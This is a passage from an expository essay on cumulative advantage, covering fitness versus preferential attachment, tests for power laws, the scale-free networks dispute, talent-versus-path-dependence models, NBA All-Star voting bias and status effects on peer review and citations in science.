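citations on average. Its date of entry no longer appears. With f = 3, for example, a paper ends with about 19c citations, and a paper that is 5% fitter ends with 17% more, even if it appears decades later. Ageing thus replaces an almost endless wait with one that lasts about as long as a paper's active life.

Golosovsky reports that Wang and colleagues validated the model on physics papers, but he objects that it needs three fitted numbers for each paper: its fitness and the timing and width of its ageing curve. With so many, a close fit to past citations is less impressive. He adds that the model assumes proportional feedback, an exponent of 1, although measurements for scientific papers suggest about 1.25.

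### New users and new generations

Existing users often have ties to the incumbent, such as files in its format or skills that apply only to its product. New users have no such ties, so a late entrant benefits when new users replace existing ones, even if the market does not grow.

Suppose an incumbent holds 90% of a market of fixed size and a challenger that is 5% fitter holds the other 10%. Users leave at random, and each replacement chooses one of the two with probability proportional to its fitness times its current number of users. On average, the challenger catches up after the market has turned over about 44 times. If it were 50% fitter, it would need about five turnovers. If nobody left and the market grew instead, the incumbent's user base would have to multiply by about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ before a challenger that is 5% fitter caught up.

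The challenger catches up much sooner if some new users ignore holdings. If a fifth of them judge only on merit and pick the challenger with probability 51.2%, it draws level after about ten turnovers instead of 44. These users split almost evenly, so they pull any lopsided market towards the middle. Even a challenger with no edge would hold about 45% after ten turnovers, and its share would then, on average, approach 50% without ever reaching it. A challenger with a 50% edge would draw level after about three turnovers.

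Newcomers may also be fitter on average than the people they replace. Ronda-Pupo and Pham (2018), in *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer*, studied authors in the *Strategic Management Journal* from 1980 to 2017. They found that newcomers were probably better at gaining citations, while veterans were better at forming collaborations.

### Is fitness just another name for success?

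Researchers usually estimate a competitor's fitness from how fast it grew, so it is circular to explain its growth by its fitness. Golosovsky notes that a node's quality is hard to estimate when the node first appears and becomes measurable only after it has gained some links.

Luck can easily look like fitness in such estimates. If equally fit pages start with one link each and have a true exponent of 0.5, about one in 50 will have 13 links or more by the time the network has grown 13-fold. Its measured exponent will then be at least 1, as if it were twice as fit as the others. An error that large is extremely unlikely for a page that starts with 100 links. Kong and colleagues found that average fitness was highest for the pages with the fewest links and levelled off at about 100 links. They interpret this as a slight boost for newcomers on the web, but they excluded pages that hardly grew,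 so luck among small pages could produce at least part of the pattern.

The opposite mistake, taking fitness for feedback, can happen when each paper gains citations at its own constant rate. If these gains are random, and 1,000 papers have ten citations while 900 have eleven, those with ten will gain an average of 11 × 900/1,000 = 9.9 more over a second period as long as the first. Golosovsky shows that if fitness varies widely enough, papers with K citations gain new ones at an average rate roughly proportional to K + 1, much as in preferential attachment. He confirmed this in a simulation of 400,000 nodes. We therefore cannot tell from average growth rates whether a leader is fitter or benefits from its lead.

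One way to avoid circular reasoning is to estimate fitness in one period and check it in another. Kong and colleagues estimated it separately for each month and could not reject the hypothesis that each page's fitness stayed constant over the year. This makes luck alone a less likely explanation for the pages that grew fast, but a page could also look consistently fit because a popular site promoted it all year, rather than because its content was better.

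A measure of quality that doesn't depend on links would be better. Kong and colleagues looked at several of the pages with the highest estimated fitness and found content that seemed useful, including a table of US crime rates since 1960. But they already knew these pages had grown quickly, and they report no similar check of slow-growing pages.

The objection matters less for forecasting than for judging merit. Fitness here means only how likely an entrant is to make the next gain when holdings are equal, so an advantage from marketing counts as much as one from content. If an estimate of fitness from early growth correctly predicts that a late entrant will overtake, it is useful whatever the source of the advantage. But it does not show that the winning page or paper was better in any other sense.

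Even a forecast requires researchers to separate fitness from feedback. Ronda-Pupo and Pham estimated both together and found a feedback exponent of only 0.29 for citations to authors in one journal. At that exponent, an incumbent with ten times a newcomer's citations gains new ones about twice as fast if the two are equally fit, so a newcomer that is twice as fit keeps pace. At the exponent of 1.25 that Golosovsky reports for scientific papers, the newcomer would have to be about 18 times as fit. The exponents may differ partly because the joint method attributes to fitness what simpler methods attribute to feedback. They also describe different things, authors in a single journal and papers across whole fields, so they don't settle which exponent a typical late entrant faces.

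## Whether heavy-tailed sizes are evidence of cumulative advantage

Preferential attachment among equals produces a power law, but so do several other processes, including some in which existing holdings have no effect on later success. A power law in sizes is therefore not enough to show that the rich got richer. Even so, *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) reports that many studies treat a power law in a network's link counts as direct evidence of preferential attachment.

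### Power laws without feedback

Suppose half of all competitors have at least one point of ability, a quarter have at least two, an eighth have at least three, and so on. Ability then has a thin-tailed exponential distribution. Suppose also that reward starts at 1 and doubles with each point. The one competitor in 1,024 who has at least ten points then earns at least 1,024. Each doubling of the reward halves the number of competitors who reach it, so rewards follow a power law with exponent 2.

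In general, let the share of people with ability above a be e^(−λa), and let someone with ability a earn e^(ba). A person earns more than x if their ability is above (ln x)/b, so the share of people who earn more than x is

e^(−λ(ln x)/b) = x^(−λ/b).

The exponent of the power law is 1 + λ/b. If each point multiplies the reward by √2 instead of 2, the exponent is 3, the same as in the Barabási–Albert model. But this contest has only one round. Giving someone extra holdings would not change anyone's reward, and every re-run would produce the same rewards.

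Differences in length of service, like differences in ability, can produce a heavy tail without cumulative advantage. Suppose a firm pays everyone on a scale that rises 5% with each year of service, and each year a random 10% of the staff leave and are replaced by new starters. Pay doubles in about 14 years, and about 23% of the staff have served that long. It quadruples in about 28 years, and about 5% have served that long. Salaries follow a power law with an exponent of about 3.2, at least up to the pay people reach at retirement. A bonus has no effect on later pay, because the scale depends only on years served.

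If the firm instead gives each person a rise of 5% of their current salary, the distribution of salaries is identical, so nobody could tell from a list of salaries which policy the firm uses. But under this policy, adding an unearned £1,000 to someone's salary would make every later rise bigger, which is cumulative advantage by the causal test.

Mixing groups with different average sizes can also produce a power law. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group with an average size of 1, 9% to one with an average of 10, 0.9% to one with an average of 100, and so on. Within each group, sizes have a thin exponential tail. In the whole population, about one person in 24 exceeds 10, one in 240 exceeds 100 and one in 2,400 exceeds 1,000.

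### Products and random growth

Multiplying many independent factors gives a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Suppose success depends on ten separate qualities, and each has an equal chance of doubling or halving the result. The median result is 1, but one person in 1,024 has all ten in their favour and gets a result of 1,024. The top 1% hold about 38% of the total. A lognormal also arises if ability follows a bell curve and reward is exponential in ability.

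A lognormal distribution can look like a power law. On a plot with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal bends downwards. In the example with ten qualities, a smooth lognormal with the same spread has a local exponent of about 2.0 at 100 times the median and 2.4 at 1,000 times. Few real data sets have enough very large values to show such a gentle bend.

The factors can also apply one after another. In Gibrat's model of random proportional growth, a random factor multiplies each firm's size every year, and large and small firms draw their factors from the same distribution. Sizes again become lognormal, and their spread keeps growing.

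Gibrat's model is a borderline case of cumulative advantage. It meets the causal test, because a firm with twice the holdings can expect twice the gains. But the extra holdings don't raise the firm's percentage growth, so the ratio between the sizes of two otherwise equal firms tends neither to grow nor to shrink. Sizes are also lognormal if the ten factors are fixed qualities that each act once, in which case there is no cumulative advantage.

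Luck is also harder to average out here than in the urn, because each random factor multiplies a firm's whole size. Suppose two firms start at the same size and typically grow by 10% a year, with random variation of about 20% a year. If one has a 5% edge, typically growing by about 10.5%, it leads after 25 years in only 53% of runs. It would need roughly 6,000 years to have a 90% chance of leading, however large the two firms were at the start.

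### Growth that only looks like feedback

Adding data on growth is not enough to make the inference sound, because wide differences in fitness can make average growth look like preferential attachment even without feedback, as Golosovsky showed. His fitness model also explains the size of a constant that preferential attachment leaves unexplained. Price assumed that a paper attracts citations as if it had one more than it has, and later measurements of this added number for papers and patents have mostly given values near one. Golosovsky shows that the number depends mainly on how widely fitness varies. For physics, economics and mathematics papers published in 1984, the spread in fitness that he measured predicts a value near one, which agrees well with the data. In Price's model, a value so small implies a power law with an exponent just above 2, whereas most of the networks in question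 have an exponent near 3.

The model without feedback cannot produce the stronger-than-proportional growth that researchers have measured for citations, and it doesn't explain why papers that cite each other tend to share other citations. Real citation networks may well combine unequal fitness with feedback. To separate their effects, researchers need records of how individual papers gained citations over time.

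### How to test for a power law

A researcher also has to establish that the sizes follow a power law. The traditional method, which dates back to Pareto's 19th-century work on wealth, is to plot a histogram on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tried this on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with exponent 2.5. Fitting a line to a simple histogram gave an exponent of about 1.4 or 1.5.

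They recommend three steps. The researcher first chooses a cutoff, since few quantities follow a power law at all sizes, and estimates the exponent from the values above it. For continuous data, the estimate is 1 plus the reciprocal of the average of ln(size/cutoff). Second, the researcher measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, then generates many artificial samples from that curve and fits each one in the same way. If fewer than 10% of the artificial samples have a larger gap than the real data, the researcher rejects the power law. Finally, the researcher compares how well the power law and its rivals, such as the lognormal, fit the same data.

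Passing the test is weak evidence of a power law when the sample is small. Clauset and colleagues found that samples of 100 values or fewer from a lognormal or an exponential distribution typically passed too. They applied the test to 24 real data sets that other researchers had claimed follow power laws, and ruled out a power law for some of them.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists call a network scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. Broido and Clauset (2019) applied these tests to 928 social, biological, technological, transport and information networks. A power law was a plausible fit for some part of the tail in only 29% of them. Only 4% met the strictest criteria, which also required an exponent between 2 and 3 and that no alternative distribution fit better. None of the social networks came close to meeting these criteria.

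| Rival distribution | Power law fits better | No clear difference | Rival fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Lognormal | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Stretched exponential | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | Not possible | 44% | 56% |

Barabási had already replied to the preprint in March 2018. He argued that a pure power law appears only in an idealised model with just growth and preferential attachment. In real networks, old nodes also link to each other, nodes age or disappear, and fitness varies, and the theory predicts how each of these changes the distribution. A power law with an exponential cutoff is one of the shapes it predicts, so he took that shape's success in the tests as support for the theory.

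He also objected to the criteria. Broido and Clauset derived several simple networks from each complicated one and required most of them to pass. A citation network, for example, yields one count for citations received and another for references made. The references don't follow a power law, partly because journals limit them, so the whole network can fail even if the citations received do follow one. In the preprint's own checks, 38% of networks simulated with preferential attachment did not qualify as plausible power laws, and none reached the strictest category. About half of the purely random networks did qualify as plausible.

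This criticism of the criteria is fair, but it doesn't reverse the main result. In the published version, Broido and Clauset also tried a rule that required only one count to pass. Networks simulated with preferential attachment then reached the strictest category, as they should, but only 18% of the real networks did.

Other researchers asked a different question rather than adjusting the threshold. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes one camp that tests finite networks as they are, and another that asks what shape a network would approach if it kept growing in the same way. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) belongs to the second camp. It compares networks with smaller random samples of themselves to test whether the link counts change with size as the theory predicts, and finds that in many networks they do. Holme adds that most of his colleagues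 had come to care more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail than whether it is exactly a power law.

Barabási's defence of preferential attachment makes a heavy tail weaker evidence for it. If the theory allows cutoffs, stretched exponentials and other shapes, then neither a failed power-law test nor a heavy tail is strong evidence about whether preferential attachment occurred. He recommends measuring preferential attachment directly, from data on when each link appeared. Broido and Clauset agree that link counts from a single date generally aren't enough to identify the mechanism, and they accept that other evidence for preferential attachment is strong in scientific citations.

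### Fighter aces, research grants and Olympic medals

Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis put more weight on tail shape in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), using it to diagnose what kind of competition produced a set of results. They examined the victories of 1,148 German fighter aces in the Second World War, the grants of 524 biologists and 1,323 computer scientists in the United States, and the medals of 446 American Olympic swimmers and 137 French Olympic fencers.

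They fitted three models to each group and gave each model an interpretation:

- A power law indicates runaway cumulative advantage, in which early gains grow into extreme dominance.
- A lognormal indicates "Relative-Fairness", in which selected competitors have repeated chances and skill can accumulate.
- A geometric distribution, which has a thin tail, indicates that luck dominates and one success hardly affects the next.

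The lognormal won in all five groups when the researchers pooled the full record. They then split the data by period, and 13 periods had enough people to analyse. The lognormal won in nine of these. The table gives the p-value for each model's fit in the other four; the researchers accepted a fit if its p-value was at least 0.05.

| Group and period | Winner | People in the tail | Winner's p-value | Lognormal's p-value |
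|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aces with a first victory in 1940 | Power law | 339 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| US swimmers, 1980–2016 | Power law | 181 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| French fencers, 1980–2016 | Power law | 42 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Biologists with a first grant in 1996–2000 | Geometric | 187 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Zhukov and colleagues link each shift to known events. In 1940, highly trained German pilots faced less prepared opponents. A few swimmers, above all Michael Phelps, won an exceptional number of medals in the later Olympic period. The biologists entered as the budget of the US National Institutes of Health was doubling, which made grants easier to win. In later cohorts, the lognormal fit better again. Zhukov and colleagues conclude that runaway dominance is not the usual pattern in such contests.

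The evidence for these shifts is weak. The lognormal also fit all four exceptions acceptably, partly because the researchers chose to analyse the largest part of each tail that a lognormal could fit. All three models fit the French fencers' data acceptably, which is unsurprising with a sample of 42 people.

Interpreting each shape is a bigger problem. Zhukov and colleagues explain the lognormal by repeated multiplicative gains. If those gains multiply what a competitor already holds, this is Gibrat's process, a form of cumulative advantage. A geometric tail doesn't rule out feedback either, because proportional feedback among equals who start together with one unit each produces exactly that distribution. The events behind the power laws, better training and an extraordinary swimmer, look more like differences in ability than early luck that grew.

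The data also omit how many chances each person had, because they include neither flights nor unsuccessful grant applications. German aces generally flew until death, injury or capture removed them from combat, so a better pilot may have won more often per flight and also survived for more flights. The study cannot separate these two effects.

### What a tail can rule out

A heavy tail can still show that a particular model is wrong. The 1,148 aces had at least 6 victories each and 30 on average, and the highest total was 353. If every ace had the same constant chance of adding another victory before his combat career ended, their totals would follow a geometric distribution, and the probability that any of them would reach 353 would be only about 1 in 1,000. Proportional feedback among equally able pilots with equal time in combat also gives a geometric distribution, so the same calculation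 counts against it. Either the pilots differed in ability or time in combat, or the feedback was stronger than proportional.

A tail can also indicate how unequal abilities would have to be if ability turned into success by a given rule. The leading ace had about 22 times as many victories as the median ace, who had 16. The table gives the ability the leader would have needed, relative to the median ace, if luck and time in combat had played no part.

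| How ability becomes victories | Leader's ability relative to the median ace |
|---|---|
| Victories proportional to ability | 22 times |
| Proportional feedback, starting from one victory each | 2.1 times |
| Victories proportional to the twentieth power of ability | 1.17 times |

With proportional feedback, the leader's holdings must grow from 1 to 353 while the median ace's grow from 1 to 16, so the leader's fitness must be ln 353/ln 16, or about 2.1, times the median ace's. Allowing for luck lowers all of these figures, because the leader among 1,148 pilots was probably lucky as well as able.

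Golosovsky's measurements give a similar figure for scientific papers. If citations involve no feedback, the spread in fitness he found makes the fittest paper in a thousand about 30 times as fit as the median one. If papers don't differ that much in quality, then feedback, luck or a steep reward for small differences must have produced part of the gap.

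## Telling ability from path dependence in records over time

A snapshot of sizes cannot show whether the winners were more able or whether early gains led to later ones. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that records of how each competitor's success built up cannot show this either, however long the records are and however many people they cover, even though path dependence links later outcomes to earlier ones and fixed ability does not.

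### An urn that matches a coin

Suppose each of a researcher's papers either succeeds or fails. In a path-dependent model, no researcher is better than any other, and each researcher's papers are draws from a Pólya urn that starts with one success ball and one failure ball. In a talent model, each researcher has a fixed chance of success, p, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across researchers, and earlier papers have no effect on later ones.

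In the talent model, a given researcher has probability p²(1 − p) of the record success, success, failure and probability p³ of three successes in a row. Averaged over all values of p, these probabilities are 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and 1/4, the same as in the urn. The two models match for every record, because the average of p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), the probability of a given record with k successes in n attempts, is k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, which is the urn's formula from the first section.

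The two models therefore have the same joint distribution, so any given complete record is as likely under one as under the other. No statistical test can tell them apart, even with data on more researchers.

The two models also make the same prediction. After eight successes in ten papers, the next paper has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of success in both. In the urn, nine of the twelve balls are success balls, and in the talent model, researchers with such a record have an average p of 75%. Past success makes future success more likely in the urn, but in the talent model it is only evidence of ability.

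This equivalence is an example of a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. The theorem concerns exchangeable records, in which reordering the outcomes does not change their probability. *Do Finetti* (2024) lists the Pólya urn as an example. If an exchangeable record of successes and failures can continue indefinitely, its probabilities are exactly those of a coin with a hidden bias, fixed before the first toss. The urn's final share corresponds to this bias. A researcher's p exists before the first paper, but the urn's final share depends largely on the early draws.

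### Twins in both directions

Gelastopoulos and colleagues extend the result to outcomes of any kind, such as earnings or citations. In their general talent model, each outcome depends on a person's fixed talent and fresh luck, by a rule that stays the same over time. In a purely path-dependent model, each outcome depends only on earlier outcomes and fresh luck. They call two models twins if they produce the same records with the same probabilities, and they prove that:

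- Every talent model has a path-dependent twin.
- A path-dependent model has a talent twin if and only if its records are exchangeable.
- If the effect of talent can change over time, every path-dependent model has a talent twin.

The first result holds because any talent model implies a probability for each possible next outcome, given everything a person has done so far. A process that draws the next outcome with those probabilities produces the same distribution of records, using only past outcomes and luck.

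The second result means that some records can rule out constant talent. With a feedback exponent of γ = 2 and one ball of each kind at the start, the sequence success, success, failure has a probability of 4%, and success, failure, success has a probability of 5%. Any model with constant talent makes these two sequences equally likely, so none can fit a large enough set of such records.

A model in which the effect of talent changes over time could still fit the records, but "talent" may then mean very little. For example, a person's talent could be a number such as 0.1101…, whose nth digit determines whether the nth attempt succeeds. Such numbers can reproduce any records of success and failure, but they aren't what people mean by ability.

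Other talent twins are more natural. In a model that researchers have applied to accidents, illnesses and publications, each event raises the rate of later ones. Suppose every scientist starts at one paper a year, and each paper adds 0.1 a year to that rate. In the talent twin, scientists differ in a fixed talent, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, and everyone's rate rises by about 10.5% a year with experience. Papers have no effect on later papers. Under both models, a scientist with 20 papers has an expected rate of three a year. The gap between prolific and unproductive scientists also widens in both, so a widening gap doesn't prove cumulative advantage.

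### The Q-model of scientific careers

The physicist Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues proposed a well-known talent model in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). In their Q-model, a paper's citations equal the scientist's talent, Q, which stays the same throughout a career, times a luck factor that varies from paper to paper. Both are lognormal, so the logarithm of a paper's citations is the sum of two normally distributed variables.

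Gelastopoulos and colleagues write out the path-dependent twin in full. After n papers, the logarithm of the next paper's citations follows a bell curve with mean

(c × a + the sum of the logarithms so far)/(n + c)

and variance

b × (1 + 1/(n + c)).

In this formula, which does not include Q, a is the average logarithm for all scientists, b is the variance of luck, and c is the variance of luck divided by the variance of talent.

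Suppose a typical paper gets 10 citations and luck has twice the standard deviation of talent, so that c = 4. If a scientist's first four papers get 40 citations each, the fifth has a median of 20 under both models. After twelve such papers, the median for the next is about 28. The median rises in the Q-model because a longer record is stronger evidence of a high Q, and in the twin because each well-cited paper directly raises the citations of later ones.

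Gelastopoulos and colleagues still regard the Q-model as the simpler explanation. The variance around the prediction falls from 1.25b before the first paper to 1.125b after the fourth. In the Q-model, it falls because each paper reduces the uncertainty about Q, but the twin has no mechanism that would explain the fall. This is a good reason to prefer the Q-model to that twin, but much weaker evidence against path dependence in general, because models that mix talent and feedback can also produce the same records.

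Even a model known to be wrong can fit well. In one condition of the Music Lab experiment, an online market for 48 unfamiliar rock songs, listeners could not see what others had downloaded, so earlier downloads could not influence later ones. Gelastopoulos and colleagues fitted a Pólya urn to these downloads anyway, with one ball per song at the start and about 0.3 of a ball added per download. The urn closely matched how unequal the songs' downloads were in each quarter of the experiment. If the same data had come from an ordinary market, a researcher could easily have concluded that earlier downloads were causing later ones.

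### The dispute over All-Star votes

Researchers may be better able to tell ability from path dependence if they can measure ability separately from success. Professional basketball is a promising case because detailed statistics exist for every player. Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2023), in *They can't all be stars*, studied selection for the All-Star game, an annual exhibition match in North America's National Basketball Association (NBA). In the years they studied, fans chose the ten starters and coaches chose the fourteen reserves.

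Players who had made the previous year's All-Star team were 61 percentage points more likely than others to make the current one. The gap fell to 4.8 points when the researchers compared players with similar backgrounds, statistics and teams before the previous vote. Part of the remaining gap arose because All-Stars went on to play better or get more playing time. After adjusting for this, the researchers attributed the last 2.4 points to voters' bias towards past All-Stars. When they also counted earlier selections, the most recent selection added 2.0 points and each earlier one added 0.4.

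In *Status Ambiguity and Multiplicity in the Selection of NBA Awards*, McMahan and Shor (2024) found coding errors in the data, including more than 1,000 player-seasons that never took place. Correcting the errors made the effects slightly larger. McMahan and Shor then added better measures of performance and repeated the analysis for the All-NBA teams, the 15 players journalists and broadcasters choose at the end of each season. The original researchers, Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker, replied with their own estimates in *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards* (2026). The table gives the main results in percentage points.

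| Analysis | Effect of the last selection | Effect of each earlier selection |
|---|---|---|
| All-Star, original data | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| All-Star, corrected data | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| All-Star, with a separate baseline for each player | 1.4 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| All-Star, with more performance measures | 1.9 | 0.42 |
| All-Star, 2026 reply | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All-NBA, with more performance measures | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
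| All-NBA, 2026 reply | 1.0 | 0.1 (not significant) |

The third row shows the equivalence problem in practice. Past selections may raise a player's chances of selection, but they are also evidence of lasting qualities that the statistics miss, such as charisma. Giving each player a separate baseline accounts for such qualities and reduces the estimated effect of past selections by almost half. The effect is no longer clearly different from zero, but its margin of error, roughly −0.05 to 0.67, also includes the 0.56 from the row above.

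McMahan and Shor argue that All-Star voters knowingly reward fame, an exciting style or a great career that is about to end. For example, Yao Ming, the league's first Chinese star, made the 2011 team despite playing only five games that season. All-NBA voters are supposed to judge the season's performance, and McMahan and Shor found no sign that earlier selections influenced them.

In their reply, Biegert and colleagues objected that this ignores the effect of the most recent selection, which is itself a bias. They also pointed out that All-Star voting takes place mid-season, while some of the added statistics included games played after the vote. With only 429 All-NBA selections in the data, a small effect could easily go undetected.

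They also found that making the All-Star team raised a player's chance of an All-NBA place later the same season by 2.8 percentage points, when the average chance is about 3%. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a player whose season was better than the statistics show would be more likely to win both honours even if the first had no effect on the second.

McMahan and Shor (2026), in *The Cultural and Symbolic Foundations of Status Hierarchies*, accept that the most recent selection has an effect and dispute only how to interpret the effect of earlier ones. They argue that the data cannot show whether past selections influence voters directly or through players' celebrity. They also doubt that lack of knowledge about the players is the main reason voters rely on past awards. In the 2023 study, past awards influenced coaches more than fans, although coaches know the players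 far better.

The two sides now largely agree on the estimates but still dispute whether rewarding fame counts as bias. Biegert and colleagues hold that the game exists to display the best players, so any other influence is a bias, whether or not voters are aware of it. McMahan and Shor reply that the criteria voters actually use define what the award means.

The causal test for cumulative advantage depends on where a player's fame came from, whether or not fame is a legitimate criterion for selection. The process is cumulative advantage if All-Star selections made the player famous and that fame won later votes. This excludes votes from a following the player already had, such as Yao's Chinese fans at his first selection.

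### Changing success while holding ability fixed

Twin models make the same predictions for records that nobody has interfered with, but different predictions about what would happen if someone changed a person's success without changing their ability. The table uses the earlier example of the researcher with eight successes in ten papers.

| | Talent model | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next paper succeeds | 75% | 75% |
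| The same chance after someone adds four unearned successes | 75% | 81% |
| Expected success rate if the career starts again | 75% | 50% |

The most direct way to change success is to assign it at random. The groups given more and less success then have the same ability on average, so any later difference beyond chance is an effect of the assignment. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, posted 400 closely matched petitions on a public website and gave them different numbers of signatures. Petitions given more signatures later attracted more from the public, which confirms positive feedback, but the effect was small. An earlier experiment with 200 petitions found no significant effect.

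Such an experiment measures the effect of a particular boost over a particular period. It does not show how much of the inequality among ordinary petitions comes from feedback, since that also depends on how much the petitions differ in appeal. A longer experiment would be needed to show whether the effect of an early boost grows or fades.

When researchers cannot assign success, they can sometimes compare people just above and just below a near-arbitrary cutoff. The two groups should be almost equally able, provided that nobody can precisely control which side they land on. Studies of research grants use this method, and some find that narrow winners later receive more funding than narrow losers. Biegert and colleagues (2023) applied it to the fan vote. Players who narrowly won a starting place were over 20 percentage points more likely to make the next year's team than those who narrowly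 missed one.

This is better evidence that selection itself matters than any of the adjusted comparisons, because it doesn't require a full measure of ability. But it applies only to players close to the cutoff, and an obvious star might gain much less from one more selection. As McMahan and Shor point out, it also covers only one season, so it can't settle the dispute over accumulated selections. Winning a place also brings both publicity and a chance to impress, and we can't tell from the threshold alone which helps.

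Parallel runs carry out the re-run test, so they measure luck directly. Runs differ by chance even without feedback, so researchers need to compare them with runs in which earlier success cannot affect later success. Over 100 attempts, the success rate of someone with a fixed 50% chance has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, compared with 29 in the urn. In the Music Lab experiment, which made this kind of comparison, songs' success varied more between runs when listeners could see earlier downloads.

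As in the Monopoly example, a competitor may do well in every run only because of where it starts. If one song always starts at the top of the list, researchers can check whether its position explains its success by giving the top position to a different song in each run.

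## The Matthew effect in science

The idea of a Matthew effect began with the study of science, where researchers have since tested it with some of the strongest causal designs. *The Matthew Effect in Science* relied largely on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, though Merton published it under his name alone. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work.

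The pattern appeared mainly in two situations. Readers of joint papers remember the name they already know, so some laureates kept their names off papers they had contributed to. And when two scientists independently reach the same result, the better-known one gets the credit. Early in his career, one physicist was irritated when a famous colleague got the credit for something he had also worked out. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, but the two injustices cancel out only for scientists who eventually become famous.

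Merton found the testimony credible because the laureates were describing an effect that benefited them. This is a good reason to believe the effect exists. But the interviews do not measure its size, and nobody checked whether the contributions were equally good.

Merton also pointed out that any honour with a fixed number of places will separate people of equal merit. He called this the phenomenon of the 41st chair, after the French Academy, which has forty seats. Descartes and Molière never held one.

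### How the effect could help science

Scientists cannot read everything in their field. Research cited by Merton found that any one chemist read about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that psychologists chose 15% to 23% of the articles they read partly by who wrote them. If famous names guide readers to important work, a discovery spreads faster when a famous scientist announces it. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he added it, the student would get too little credit.

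This benefit depends on names being a good guide, and sometimes they mislead. The Royal Society rejected John Waterston's classic paper on the velocity of molecules as nonsense. A committee of the British Association turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing, then found merit in it after learning he had written it.

Language models could become another guide of this kind. A highly cited paper appears more often in a model's training text, so the model may suggest it more readily than an equally relevant paper with few citations. That would strengthen feedback even if no reader cared about fame. Researchers could test for this bias by asking a model to suggest references for papers written after its training ended, then comparing its suggestions with the references those papers cite. Human authors may also favour well-known papers, so the model adds to the bias only if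 its suggestions are more highly cited than theirs.

### Credit and resources

A bias in credit means the same work earns more recognition under a famous name. Recognition can also bring money, equipment and good students, which help a scientist do better work. Early success can then lead to later success even if every reader judges each paper on its merits.

Merton reported that six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the doctorate holders who later won a Nobel Prize. Better resources could explain this difference, but so could the most promising students choosing the best universities. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare scientists or papers that are nearly equal in quality but differ in status or funding.

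### One manuscript under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, in effect repeated Rayleigh's accident as an experiment. They used a finance paper by two of their own team members from the same university: Vernon L. Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The table covers those who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received one of three versions of the manuscript.

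| Author shown on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper's figures and tables better ratings. A reviewer who is unsure whether a paper is sound might reasonably treat a laureate's record as evidence that it is, but this is harder to defend for features the reviewer can check directly.

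Other invitations named an author, and of the researchers who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper under Smith's name and 29% under Inoua's. Those who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper more mildly, which partly offset the bias against him. His remaining disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was significant.

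The effect of Smith's name is large, but it implies weak feedback in terms of the earlier models. Reviewers let the paper through 77% of the time under Smith's name and 35% of the time under Inoua's, a ratio of about 2.2. Smith had about 1,300 times as many citations, so if citations count as holdings, the feedback exponent γ at this step is only about 0.1. Fame can also help at other steps, such as attracting readers and funding, so the total feedback may be considerably stronger. The estimate also comes from a single manuscript at one journal, with an unusually large gap in fame between the two authors.

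### A new honour and old papers

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested whether a scientist's existing papers gain citations when the scientist's status rises. They studied life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. An appointment brings prestige and a large research budget, but the budget cannot improve papers already in print.

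"Matthew: Effect or Fable?" matched 3,636 papers by future Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year and had almost the same citation history up to the HHMI appointment. Afterwards, the HHMI papers gained only slightly more citations than their matches, and the difference soon faded.

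The gain came mainly from papers published in the year before the appointment. On average, these received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their matches, which received 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Papers published two years before the appointment showed no gain, and those published three or more years before it showed none as a group.

Among the recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on novel topics and for scientists who were less eminent when HHMI chose them. This suggests that readers rely on status most when they have little other information about a paper's quality, which would also explain why the effect on reviewers was so much larger.

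Azoulay and colleagues also show that researchers can easily overestimate the effect of status. When they compared papers written after the HHMI appointment and matched the scientists by their past records, the HHMI papers received about 10 more citations each. When they also matched the papers by journal, the advantage shrank by more than a third, so part of the apparent status effect was probably a difference in the quality of the papers.

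The small effect on old papers may not apply to less distinguished scientists. Everyone in the comparison group had already won a prize, so the test measures the effect of added status on scientists who were already eminent. The larger effect on recent papers is less certain, because a paper less than a year old has a short citation history and HHMI's selectors may have recognised promise that the matching did not account for.

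### A funding line in the Netherlands

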